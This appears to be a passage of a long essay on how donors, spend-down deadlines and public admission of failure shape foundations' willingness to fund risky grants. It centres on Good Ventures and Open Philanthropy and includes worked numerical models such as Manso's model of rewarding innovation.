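Some evidence suggests that reputation wasn't the whole explanation. Moskovitz kept funding national political work because he believed in it, even though it made him anxious about retribution. A commenter pointed out that most of the bad press in the previous year had been about subjects Good Ventures would keep funding, such as AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that the criticism would continue, but hoped that doing less would attract less of it.

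Attention doesn't fully explain the policy either. Many AI safety researchers used Lightcone's website and campus, and AI safety was the field Moskovitz most wanted to focus on. Habryka therefore called the policy a blacklist of people and methods rather than a shorter list of priorities. Moskovitz answered that broad cuts were the practical way to remove the areas causing trouble. He thought Habryka's community had made too much room for people with fringe opinions, and that its habit of judging ideas separately from the people who held them encouraged this.

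The two accounts overlap more than the argument between them suggests. When Habryka guessed that the donors cared about their public reputation, or about "weird" work that might harm them in other ways, Moskovitz at first called this basically right. He took that back when readers began quoting it as confirmation that the cuts were about reputation. He said he couldn't divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". That responsibility seems to explain more of the cases than reputation or attention alone.

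Habryka's claim about staff doesn't depend on who is right about the donor's motive. Whether the donor fears journalists or is tired, staff have to guess the donor's answer if they can seldom ask about an odd grant.

### Whether an endowed regranter would have helped

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures make one large, irrevocable gift to a legally independent regranter. If the regranter later funded something strange, Good Ventures could truthfully say that it had no control over the decision.

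Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse, and he came to agree. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group's unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, who had not even voted for Boudin. A public statement explaining this helped only a little.

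This was an ordinary grant, and the link to Boudin was weak. A fund created to pay for work that Good Ventures wouldn't support would be easier to trace back to its donor. Having another large funder in the field didn't protect Moskovitz either. He complained that after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, outsiders saw him as one more follower of Sam Bankman-Fried's worldview.

Habryka agreed that an endowment would not shield the donor, and he thought that adding layers between a donor and a project just to hide the connection damages trust. He still favoured the idea because it would have given applicants another funder whose money Good Ventures could not take back, but by 2024 he thought it was too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea in some years if finding other donors proved impossible.

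An endowed regranter would therefore have protected grantees from the donor better than it would have protected the donor from critics. It would also have had its own trustees and staff, spending money that someone else had made, and in time they could have become as cautious as those at any other foundation.

Open Philanthropy had already given other funders money to distribute. Its 2022 Regranting Challenge awarded $150 million to organisations, including the Gates Foundation, for work in fields where they had more expertise than Open Philanthropy did. Critics would find it harder to make a scandal of those grants than of a fund for research on insect suffering.

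### How staff can become more cautious than the donor

A living donor replaces many people's limited vetoes with one broad veto. This gives the parasitologist a better chance, because only one person has to like her study instead of three. But the donor can also reject a whole subject in an afternoon, and there is nobody to appeal to. Staff also have to allow for that veto when they can't speak to the donor.

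Suppose an officer gains 1 unit of trust from a grant the donor is glad to have made and loses 9 units from one the donor regrets. If q is the chance of regret, recommending a grant brings the officer, on average,

(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q.

The officer should recommend a proposal only if the chance that the donor will regret it is below 10 percent. Suppose 50 unusual proposals arrive, and the donor would be happy with 40 of them and regret 10. The officer can't tell which are which, so each has a 20 percent chance of regret. The officer therefore recommends none of them, and the donor misses 40 projects they would have been happy with.

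If the officer could spend 15 minutes asking about each proposal, the questions would take twelve and a half hours in total and 40 projects would get their money. Without that time, the officer will recommend only projects that are plainly harmless. A donor's wish to avoid risky associations could in this way turn into the rule Habryka described, that the risk had to be obviously low.

Applicants, like staff, guess at what the donor wants. Those who expect a refusal may never apply, or may drop the part of a plan they think the donor would dislike. Based on Habryka's account, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a "chilling effect" on people at Open Philanthropy. He said he had not wanted this and would try to reduce it.

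Commenters asked for a full list of the dropped areas, but Moskovitz thought that every extra detail gave people something more to attack, and chose to be "less legible instead". He had reason to think so, since he spent hours answering criticism in that discussion and at one point said he regretted having spoken up. But his reluctance made it harder to guess which areas he had dropped, and a researcher who doesn't know where the boundary lies has to stay well away from it.

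Some people believed rumours that Good Ventures would refuse to fund any policy work even slightly to the right of centre. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff said the real limits were fuzzy but much narrower, and that they had more trouble finding strong right-of-centre projects than finding money for them. Habryka doubted this and thought Open Philanthropy didn't meet most of the people who could do such work. Both accounts could be true if those people had heard the rumours and stayed away.

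This doesn't prove that staff became more cautious than Moskovitz. Nobody has published a list of the grants they held back, and some of their guesses may have been correct. A donor could test such guesses by reviewing twenty proposals that staff had dropped and saying which ones deserved a hearing. If half of them did, staff have been guessing badly. The exercise would take an afternoon, and staff would learn more from it than from a general request to be bold.

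### Depending on one donor

Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes, which includes AI safety. Suppose a field has 20 groups, each with its own donor, and each donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. On average, two groups lose their funding each year, and the other donors might rescue them. If one donor with the same chance of leaving funds all 20, the average loss is still two groups a year, but in most years no group loses funding. When the donor does leave, all 20 lose their funding at once, and no other donor who knows the field is left to rescue them.

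The field had briefly seemed less dependent. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared, he felt more donors were on the way, but that he no longer felt this after it collapsed.

Habryka partly blamed Open Philanthropy. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let donors other than Tallinn give through a shared system. He asked Open Philanthropy to help pay to build and run it. He said that after six months of delay, staff told him they would fund only his work on LessWrong. He conceded that it was reasonable to think Tallinn should pay. He was more bothered that people at or close to Open Philanthropy had discouraged the work for years. Moskovitz said he was sorry if this had happened. He regretted the time the field had recently lost and accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

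Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about what attracts new donors. Moskovitz had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders and thought its stranger projects were partly to blame. Habryka thought those same projects had drawn in Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. A commenter who worked on animal welfare thought that cheap, promising ideas such as stunning shrimp before slaughter got funding only because effective altruists were willing to consider odd questions, whereas other animal groups were already running campaigns for chickens. Some donors fit each account, but nobody has asked enough of them to settle the disagreement.

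Moskovitz said his power came from the lack of other donors rather than from any formal control, and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. He is probably right about the source of his power, so resigning would have changed little. Staff who need one person's money will keep trying to work out what that person wants, even if that person has no vote.

Even grantees with strong evidence behind them depend on the donor's circumstances. GiveWell, whose recommended charities are among the most thoroughly studied, had not expected Coefficient Giving's support to continue past 2025. Coefficient Giving renewed it partly because it had revised its estimates of how much good the money did, and partly because Good Ventures had more assets available. The change in assets helped GiveWell, but GiveWell could not control it, just as the shrimp researchers could not control the donor's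 attention.

### The partial reversal and the search for other donors

On October 1, 2025, less than a year and a half after the cuts, Berger updated his original post to say that Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and a few smaller subjects, including research on humanity's long-term future. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

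A foundation with a large board might have needed years to leave these subjects and years more to return. Good Ventures could do both quickly because so few people had to change their minds. A grantee can't reverse course as easily. A research group that has laid off its staff can't rehire them based only on a forum comment, especially one that promises to look at each case separately.

Berger did not think the update changed much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors. In November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to make this clear. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* says that many outsiders had treated the organization and Good Ventures as the same thing, and calls this a fair assumption given the organization's history.

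Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025 by mid-November. Since it directed over $1 billion in total in 2025, other donors probably supplied about a fifth. It also turned its program areas into funds that several donors can join. Twelve partners had committed over $125 million to its fund to reduce lead poisoning. Donors who want to choose for themselves can ask for a list of suggested grants instead.

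When a funder has several donors, staff can take a proposal that one donor dislikes to another, but only if the second donor cares about the same field. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of the more than $300 million that outside donors gave over two years went to global health. Lead poisoning, for example, is easy to explain, and a donor who pays to reduce it risks little bad press. The fields that most needed a second donor seem to have gained the least from this money, though new donors from AI companies may change that.

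Habryka's Lightcone Commons, which *Good Discourse Needs Leadership* puts at $35 million a quarter, may also let Moskovitz fund AI safety alongside people he disagrees with. He can leave the grants he dislikes to donors who want them, though critics may still blame him for being associated with the recipients.

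## How an end date changes what a foundation can risk

Most donors set up their foundations to last forever. Some choose a closing date instead, or tell their trustees to spend the whole endowment within a generation. Bridgespan Group's *Six Pathways to Enduring Results* cites surveys that estimate 8 to 12 percent of foundations are spend-down foundations like these. A spend-down foundation can give more each year and has less to protect as it nears the end, and either might make it more willing to take risks.

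### More money each year

Suppose an endowment earns 5 percent a year after inflation. If a foundation wants to spend E dollars in n equal yearly payments, each payment is

0.05 × E / (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ).

With $1 billion, the results are as follows.

| Life of the foundation | Paid out each year | Total paid after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | $50 million | $1 billion |
| 40 years | $58 million | $1.17 billion |
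| 20 years | $80 million | $1.6 billion |
| 10 years | $130 million | $1.3 billion |

The perpetual foundation still has its $1 billion after 20 years. After about 32 years it has paid out as much as the 20-year foundation did in total, and it can keep making grants. Closing early is therefore better only if early grants do more good than later ones. A foundation that spends $80 million a year instead of $50 million can also still spend it all on safe projects, such as hospital wings.

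### Less to protect

Suppose a controversial grant adds one percentage point to the chance that a foundation loses its endowment. The expected loss is $10 million if the foundation has $1 billion left, but $1 million if it has $100 million left. If the grant would do $3 million more good than a safe one, the foundation should make it only in the second case.

But this effect comes late. The 20-year foundation starts with as much to lose as the perpetual one. After ten years it still has $620 million, and with two years to go it has about $150 million. Few grants endanger a whole endowment, even when they anger politicians, and a failed laboratory study loses only the money spent on it. Having less to protect could make a foundation more willing to fund controversial work, but it shouldn't much change its willingness to fund uncontroversial work that will probably fail.

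People at a perpetual foundation also have jobs and positions to protect. One trustee who wanted to close a foundation told the researcher Francie Ostrower that the other board members, who had never known the donor, refused because they enjoyed the prestige of their seats. When a foundation has a closing date, its trustees can't expect to keep their seats forever.

The end date could make program officers more nervous, though. Staff who aren't about to retire will need other jobs when the foundation closes, and a string of failed grants may be hard to explain in an interview.

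### Olin and the Gates Foundation

John M. Olin, a businessman, wanted his foundation to spend his entire bequest within a generation, and it closed in late 2005. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Olin Winding Down* points out that this avoided the risk that later generations would have a different funding philosophy. The foundation spent more on law and economics, the study of how laws affect economic behaviour, than on any other project. It also helped launch the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. National Review (2005), a conservative magazine, compared the foundation to a source of venture capital.

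Olin was never an especially large giver, so its influence suggests that it chose well. The closing date probably helped by keeping the money with people who shared the donor's convictions. That would protect an unusual cause from cautious successors, but it wouldn't make individual grants more likely to fail. Investment returns, often 12 to 18 percent a year, also let the foundation spend heavily and keep going, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, an account of the closure, warns that a deadline tempts staff to focus on spending the money rather than spending it well.

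The Gates Foundation already planned to close within 20 years of Bill Gates's death. In May 2025, Gates set a fixed closing date of December 31, 2045 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World’s Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter*). The foundation expects to spend $200 billion by then, or about $10 billion a year, which is only slightly more than the roughly $9 billion a year it was already spending. Gates said the foundation was not keeping money for "some weird legacy thing" (RBC-Ukraine's *Bill Gates announces 2045 closure of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*).

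So far the Gates Foundation has narrowed its work rather than taken on stranger projects. In *The road to 2045*, it promises more focus on a few priorities, such as child health and infectious disease, along with "swinging for the fences until 2045". It plans to end a US anti-poverty programme that it started in 2022 with a $460 million commitment. The programme aimed to help 50 million people, but the foundation said it had not assessed its impact against that goal, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that the foundation would keep favouring proven investments.

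A short list of priorities can still include very risky research, such as work on a new vaccine. Governments cut foreign aid at about the same time, which gave the foundation another reason to concentrate on global health. The end date is also almost 20 years away, so it may not have changed much yet.

### What leaders of closing foundations report

The Atlantic Philanthropies, which Chuck Feeney founded with a fortune from duty-free shops, is the largest limited-life foundation to have finished its grantmaking. According to its own *From Alpha to Omega*, it built a website to pass on lessons from 35 years of programmes and to promote "giving while living". We can't tell from its history whether having an end date made it bolder, because nobody knows what it would have funded without one. Atlantic also gave $119,000 for a study of foundations with an end date. That study is better evidence,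 although Atlantic had an interest in the subject.

For *Limited Life Foundations* (2009), Ostrower used her earlier survey of foundations with paid staff, in which 70 of about 850 private foundations planned to close. She then interviewed 31 leaders of 29 foundations that had planned to close or been undecided.

In the survey, foundations planning to close and perpetual foundations gave similar answers about most of their grantmaking. Those planning to close were more likely to make unrestricted grants often (46 percent, compared with 36 percent), but no more likely to make long-term grants. They were less likely to seriously consider unsolicited proposals (42 percent, compared with 59 percent), so the parasitologist would find it harder to have one considered at a closing foundation. The end date may not be the cause, because half of the closing foundations had a living donor, compared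 with 21 percent of the others, and foundations with living donors fund fewer unsolicited proposals.

In interviews, leaders most often said the end date led them to give more than the legal minimum. Over a third said it had no influence on them. A couple thought it encouraged innovation, while one thought it made people more cautious because they would not get a second chance. Another admitted that the pressure to spend had led to some poor grants.

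The numbers are small, and people may not notice why their own habits change. But if an end date usually made foundations much bolder, more than a couple of leaders should have mentioned it. Ostrower's study provides stronger evidence of faster giving by closing foundations than of greater risk-taking.

Many of the foundations were still far from closing, and over half of the leaders had not planned for it. One chief executive said the date focuses people's thinking only later. That may explain why the Johnson Center's *Time-limited Foundations* (2022) concluded instead that an end date influences "each and every aspect" of a foundation. It drew on two years of discussions among leaders who had formed a group to talk about closing, so they had probably thought about the date more than most.

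Later surveys don't settle the matter. *A Date Certain* (Center for Effective Philanthropy, 2017) describes two studies in which only one in six foundation chief executives thought spending down held substantial promise for increasing foundations' impact. In the 2016 study, 19 percent were not sure. Most foundations are perpetual, so these were mainly opinions about something the chief executives had never tried.

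### Large gifts, lost funders and long waits

A closing foundation may favour large, established institutions because they can use large sums. Suppose it has $300 million to spend in its last three years. It could pay for 333 studies the size of the parasitologist's, or give ten universities $30 million each. The second plan takes far less work and might put the donor's name on ten buildings. Ostrower found some evidence of this bias, and several foundation leaders complained that applicants had begun asking for large legacy gifts.

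Small grantees can suffer most when the money stops. One foundation in Ostrower's study was the only large one in its region, and its leader expected that some of the groups it supported might have to close. Foundations tried to prevent this by offering matching grants, helping with fundraising or refusing to become any group's dominant funder. One hoped that other donors would see its support as a seal of approval, and said they sometimes had.

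A field can suffer when its main funder closes, even if rich universities support it. Three years after Olin closed, the economist Robert Litan said that law and economics had lost its momentum and its funding (Fortune, *Law and economics 2.0*, 2008). He also thought the field had become too mathematical and hard to understand, so the closure was probably only part of the problem.

A deadline also rules out some slow projects. One foundation in Ostrower's study stayed out of an area because it didn't think it could have an impact in the time it had left. The parasitologist's drug might take fifteen years. A foundation with ten years left could pay for her first study, but someone else would have to fund the later trials. A perpetual foundation could wait for her results and then decide whether to fund those trials itself.

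Waiting can also be worthwhile when a funder expects to learn which causes matter most. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, described a budget of 5 percent of available capital a year, and grants were well below even that. He imagined four developments that might make money much more useful later, including an urgent need for billions of dollars to reduce risks from AI. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of making later money five times as useful as a gift to GiveWell's top charities in 2016, the chance of at least one was

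1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent.

Saved money would then be worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as money given immediately, even if it did no good in the other cases. Karnofsky called his conclusion very tentative, and the probabilities were only illustrations. But the example shows why a funder worried about AI might have chosen to give slowly at first.

### What Tuna and Moskovitz have promised

Tuna and Moskovitz have not announced a closing date for Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they aimed to give away the majority of their net worth within their lifetimes. In their founders' letter, they put the share at "the vast majority" and promise to continue until they have moved "the last dollar out the door".

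That is a weak deadline because Moskovitz is 42, so a lifetime could easily mean another 40 years. In the earlier example, a 40-year foundation pays out $58 million a year, only $8 million more than one that lasts forever. The couple could keep their promise for decades while giving at nearly the pace of a perpetual foundation.

They are moving faster than that. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that they had given more than $5 billion and were approaching "a spend-down rate". She regretted how long they had taken to act on lead poisoning. The organisation had identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but waited for more data while lead continued to harm children's brains.

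In early 2025 the couple also moved their stake in Anthropic, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a *New York Times* article reposted by Jacobine (2026). The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit, and nobody has said when it must spend the money.

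### Why they are giving faster in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The first reason it gives is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, sooner than many experts had expected. Money meant to prevent a disaster is of little use afterward, so a funder that believes this should hurry even if it plans to exist forever.

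The reasons are different for global health. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the most important reason was that Coefficient Giving expected more money later, from both Good Ventures and other donors. The second reason was rapid AI progress, partly because AI might make the world so much richer that less aid would be needed. The third was Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster.

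A funder that expects other donors to give more later has a reason to give now, because the best projects get funded first and each further dollar does less good. Suppose the good done in a year grows with the square root of the money spent, so four times the money does twice as much good. Other donors will give $100 million each year, this year and next, and may add $600 million next year. A funder with $200 million can split it evenly between the two years or spend it all now.

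| | Split evenly | Spend it all now |
|---|---|---|
| The extra $600 million arrives | 42.4 | 43.8 |
| It doesn't arrive | 28.3 | 27.3 |

In this example, spending everything now is better if the extra money has more than about a 42 percent chance of arriving. Grantees also need time to hire people and expand. If they start growing this year, they can use next year's money better, which is another reason to spend early.

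The new money is far from certain. In July, Berger estimated in Asterisk that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic might have $400 billion for philanthropy, and thought they could plausibly spend 10 percent of it, or $40 billion, a year. Reich replied that in earlier waves of wealth, rich people gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity (KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*), but they can take years to give it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the money may never come and calls the current increase in giving a one-off surge.

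Beliefs about AI timing therefore explain much of the faster giving to AI safety, but less of the increase for global health. The expected donations also depend on AI, because AI companies created most of the wealth behind them. But those donations would still be a reason to give faster if transformative AI were 30 years away, as long as the companies kept their value. An end date explains little of the change, because the couple had made their lifetime promise by 2012 and were still giving slowly in 2016. Their wish to spend faster contributed, but Coefficient Giving says it deferred to that wish more once it expected more money.

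Faster giving has not always meant riskier giving. The largest increase went to GiveWell's recommendations, which Coefficient Giving describes as largely safer than its research and policy grants. In AI safety, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, which should help unusual proposals. But staff time is scarce, and one large grant to a familiar group takes less work than many small grants to unfamiliar ones. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger warned that growth and more donors would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, and said he wanted to keep making some bets that seemed weird.

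## Admitting failure in public

A funder that makes bets most people find weird will accumulate failures. People who praise foundations for "embracing failure" often treat three separate practices as one. The first is tolerating a failed grant internally, so that the officer who recommended it keeps their job and standing. The second is telling outsiders that the grant failed. The third is standing by a grant that the foundation still thinks was right when outsiders attack it, and putting up with the criticism.

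Tolerating failure, publishing it and standing by a grant affect staff differently. If the parasitologist finds nothing and her officer's colleagues treat the study as a fair bet, the officer will be readier to recommend the next one. In the credit-and-blame model, tolerance lowers the blame. Publishing the failure can raise it again, because strangers can now blame the officer too, although staff may find it easier to admit failures if the president does so first. Standing by a grant matters even before it produces results. If a newspaper mocks the study in its first month and the foundation defends it, every officer learns that the foundation can stand by an odd grant despite bad press. An apology would teach them the opposite, whatever the foundation's internal policy on failure.

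### Manso's model

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso worked out when an employer should tolerate failure. He imagines a worker who either succeeds or fails in each of two periods. The worker can use a conventional method with known odds, try a new method with unknown odds, or shirk.

Say the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 40 percent chance at first, but a success suggests that it works and raises its chance to 90 percent. After a failure, the worker goes back to the conventional method. Using the conventional method twice brings one success on average. Trying the new one brings

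0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06.

The new method is the worse choice for the first period alone, but what the worker learns makes up for it. If p is the conventional method's chance of success, q the new method's chance at first and s its chance after a success, the new method is worth trying when

q ≥ p / (1 + s − p),

which is about 36 percent here.

Whether a program officer tries it depends on what the foundation rewards. The table shows how many bonuses the officer can expect.

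| What earns a bonus | Conventional method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Early success only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Any success, but an early failure means dismissal | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Any success, with a secure job | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Late success only, with a secure job | 0.50 | 0.66 |

New methods usually take more work and more awkward meetings. If the officer minds that extra trouble as much as losing a tenth of a bonus, the new method is worth choosing only under the last scheme.

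Under that scheme, an officer could do nothing in the first period, use the conventional method in the second and still earn half a bonus on average. To discourage this, Manso proposes paying more for two successes in a row. In this example, the new method produces two in a row 36 percent of the time and the conventional one 25 percent, so a second straight success also suggests that the officer tried something new. An early success alone earns nothing, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one.

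It can even make sense to pay for early failure. If the conventional method fails 10 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent, someone who tries the new one is seven times as likely to fail. Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is at least as good a sign of it as two successes. In that case, someone who fails twice may earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails, according to Manso's summary, *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). Shirkers fail too, so the employer still has to offer a large reward for repeated success.

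To match the model, a foundation would have to promise officers, before they choose their grants, that they won't lose their jobs or budgets over early failures. It would also have to tell them promptly about results and reward later successes. The officers must also believe the promise. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't encourage exploration as cheaply as one long contract, and sometimes can't encourage it at all.

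Few foundations could easily keep such a promise. A new president may ignore what the last one said. According to Bridgespan, Paul Brest, who ran the Hewlett Foundation, came to favour term limits for staff to keep ideas fresh. But an officer who must leave in a few years won't be there when a drug succeeds after fifteen years. A foundation could partly fix this by tracking old grants and crediting the people who recommended them, wherever they now work.

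Every success in the model is also equally large, whereas a funder of long shots hopes for a success worth hundreds of ordinary ones. Manso accepts that if a very large success could come early, the best contract might reward it immediately. In the model, the officer and the employer have to know about a failure, but the public doesn't.

### Lemonade and laboratories

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* by having people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and a spot in the business district. The most profitable spot was by the school, but people who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other things, such as the recipe or the price, to match the old manager's profit.

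Forty percent of those paid half of all their profits ended up by the school, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 80 percent of those paid half the profits from only the last ten rounds. When Ederer and Manso warned people on this last scheme that poor early profits would end the game, the figure fell to 45 percent. When they added a payment for anyone cut off early, it rose to 65 percent.

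The fixed-wage group most resembles a foundation's staff. Nobody punished them for failing, and they explored a lot, but only 55 percent kept careful records, compared with 82 percent of those whose pay depended on later profits. Removing the penalty helped, but rewarding later success helped more. But the game took about an hour and gave results after every round, so it is weak evidence about grants that take ten years.

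Medical research is a closer comparison. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants. Hughes funding lasts five years and is often renewed, and the institute urges researchers to take risks, according to MIT News. The government grants had shorter review cycles, fixed deliverables and renewal policies that were less forgiving of failure. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research.

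The effect may be too large to be true, according to the blog Nintil, which also points out that the institute funds a narrow elite. The institute's scientists also got longer funding, more freedom and a prestigious title, so it's hard to tell how much tolerance of failure contributed. Still, this is better evidence than any foundation's own account of its culture. The scientists also didn't have to admit their failures in public.

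### Hewlett's worst grants

Hartnell's *Paul Brest Interview*, from about three years after Brest became Hewlett's president, describes how the foundation's staff met every quarter to discuss their least successful grants. They asked whether they had researched the grantee badly or relied on a weak theory, and found that many projects suffered when a leader left. Brest added that a grant can fail even when nobody did anything wrong, which is what an officer whose risky grant has failed most needs to hear from a president.

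Brest also introduced a contest for the worst grant. According to Remaley's *Foundations Fail at Failing*, each department had to name a grant that fell short and say what went wrong. Bridgespan's *The Worst Grant Contest* (2013) reports that program officers were reluctant at first but later embraced the contest. Making every department enter probably helped, since nobody had to volunteer.

Hewlett published some failures too. In 2007 it released an 81-page report on how its $20 million anti-poverty programme in three San Francisco Bay Area neighbourhoods failed. "The only thing at stake is our egos," said Brest, its president, quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Make New Efforts to Discuss Failures* (2007). That may be true for a president, but an officer also risks their career, and a grantee risks losing its other funders.

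Hewlett made risky grants under Brest, including the climate campaigns that were likely to fail. Bridgespan's *Define "big bet"* (2013) reports that Brest considered Hewlett's grants to create ClimateWorks, an environmental organisation, far riskier than a $100 million grant to the University of California, Berkeley. But Brest wanted both bold grants and frank reviews, so the reviews may not have led to the grants. To find out whether they did, Hewlett would have to compare the odds of success that officers wrote down before and after the contest began.

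Discussing failure may do more to help staff stop bad projects. *Being Transparent about Failure "Best Failure" Awards*, published by Candid, describes another foundation's internal prize. The entries showed that managers felt obliged to finish projects even when they clearly weren't working, so the foundation held a workshop called "Dare to Stop". If staff stop failing projects sooner, each risky project costs less and the foundation can afford more of them.

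Schieber (2026), in *Failure as a KPI*, suggests going further and setting a target for failure. Manso describes how Bank of America told the team testing new services in 25 of its branches to aim for a 30 percent failure rate. Only 10 percent of the first year's experiments failed. The team's leader feared that with too many failures "we just won't be accepted", so the team evidently didn't believe the target would protect it. Staff who do believe in a target, however, can meet it by making careless grants.

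### GiveWell's list of mistakes

GiveWell keeps a public page of its mistakes, with more than 40 entries going back to 2006. It covers preventable errors that may have affected decisions and taught lessons, especially any that might make donors reconsider. It leaves out errors that mainly reduced GiveWell's productivity or growth.

Some entries are trivial, such as wrong information on the homepage, but others are embarrassing. In 2007 the founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted GiveWell in blog comments and emails, sometimes hiding who they were, and the board penalised them. More recently, GiveWell assumed that only 5 percent of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get a mosquito net from another source. Newer evidence suggested that the figure for young children was 25 to 50 percent, so the programme may have been 15 to 30 percent less cost-effective than GiveWell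 had thought.

GiveWell has also started reviewing grants two or three years after making them. Twelve days after publishing its first two reviews, it found an error in one and rechecked both, according to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*.

GiveWell's list of its mistakes probably makes donors trust it more, but there is no sign that the list led to riskier grants. Few of the entries concern failed grants. GiveWell usually responded to a mistake by adding another check, such as a weekly audit of uploaded files, or training on cryptocurrency scams after one cost it $4,600. Such checks make sense for a funder whose donors expect reliable estimates, but they give an officer no reason to think it's acceptable to back a project that will probably fail.

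### Doubts published in advance

Open Philanthropy published doubts about some grants before anyone knew the results. When it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 in 2016, it wrote that it had strong reservations about the institute's research. The same year, Karnofsky predicted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and underinformed, and conceded they might be right. He also disclosed that he lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that he didn't ask friends to stay out of grant decisions.

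Publishing doubts when a grant is made can protect an officer better than a confession afterwards, because if the grant fails, the officer can point to a page showing that everyone knew the risks. Publishing its reservations about the institute didn't stop Open Philanthropy from later giving it a much larger grant. But Open Philanthropy had already decided to fund long shots, and that policy led it to publish its doubts.

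A vague doubt is also hard to learn from, since a warning that a project "may not work" can't be proved wrong. If a funder published a probability of success for every grant, outsiders could compare its estimates with the results. If it gave each of 100 projects a 10 percent chance and 40 of them succeeded, it would have funded much safer projects than it believed.

The Long-Term Future Fund went into even more detail. In July 2018 its manager, Nick Beckstead, divided $917,000 among four established organisations. A new committee took over, and in April 2019 it recommended about the same amount for 23 projects, many run by individuals. Habryka, a committee member, wrote most of the explanations, and some were very long.

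The most criticised grant was $28,000 to give winners of mathematics olympiads printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction about scientific reasoning. Anyone can read it free online, and critics thought the grant wasteful and embarrassing. Habryka kept defending it as a cheap way to reach unusually talented young people. Because he had explained his reasoning, critics could dispute his assumptions, for example that the winners would read the book.

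In this case, the riskier grants and the detailed write-ups both began with a new committee, so the write-ups can't explain the shift to riskier grants. The criticism didn't reverse that shift, since the next round again included many individuals and small projects.

But the fund later described most of its 327 grants from 2022 and early 2023 only briefly, and let recipients ask for anonymity. Fear of criticism may have played a part, but the number of grants is enough to explain the short descriptions. At two hours each, full write-ups would have taken one person about 16 weeks.

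### Wytham Abbey

In 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, used a grant from Open Philanthropy to buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. It planned to hold conferences and workshops there. The purchase drew wide attention soon after the FTX Future Fund collapsed, and critics ridiculed the effective altruism movement, known for finding cheap ways to save lives, for buying a mansion.

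The purchase price overstates the cost, because the charity could resell the house. If it had bought the house for £15 million and sold it for £12 million, the cost would have been £3 million plus upkeep. This argument is sound, but it takes longer to explain than a headline like "£15 million manor house" allows. In 2024 Effective Ventures announced that it would sell the house, and Berger has since said publicly that he regrets the grant.

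Staff could conclude from that regret that the house was a poor use of money, or that a funder will disown any grant that attracts enough ridicule. The first lesson would help them choose a better grant next time, but the second would push them toward a safer one. A leader who regrets a grant can help by explaining whether it looked like a mistake given what was known at the time, and whether it would still look like one if nobody had complained.

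It is not clear that riskier grants followed. Good Ventures stopped funding several unusual subjects in 2024, but Moskovitz had other reasons for that. The purchase of the conference centre is also a poor test of whether Open Philanthropy could tolerate failure because, unlike with a scientific long shot, the main danger was always how it would look.

### More to attack

When a foundation publishes its failures, other funders can avoid spending their own money repeating them. Brest compares this to hospitals, where doctors meet to discuss deaths and complications and increasingly share what they learn.

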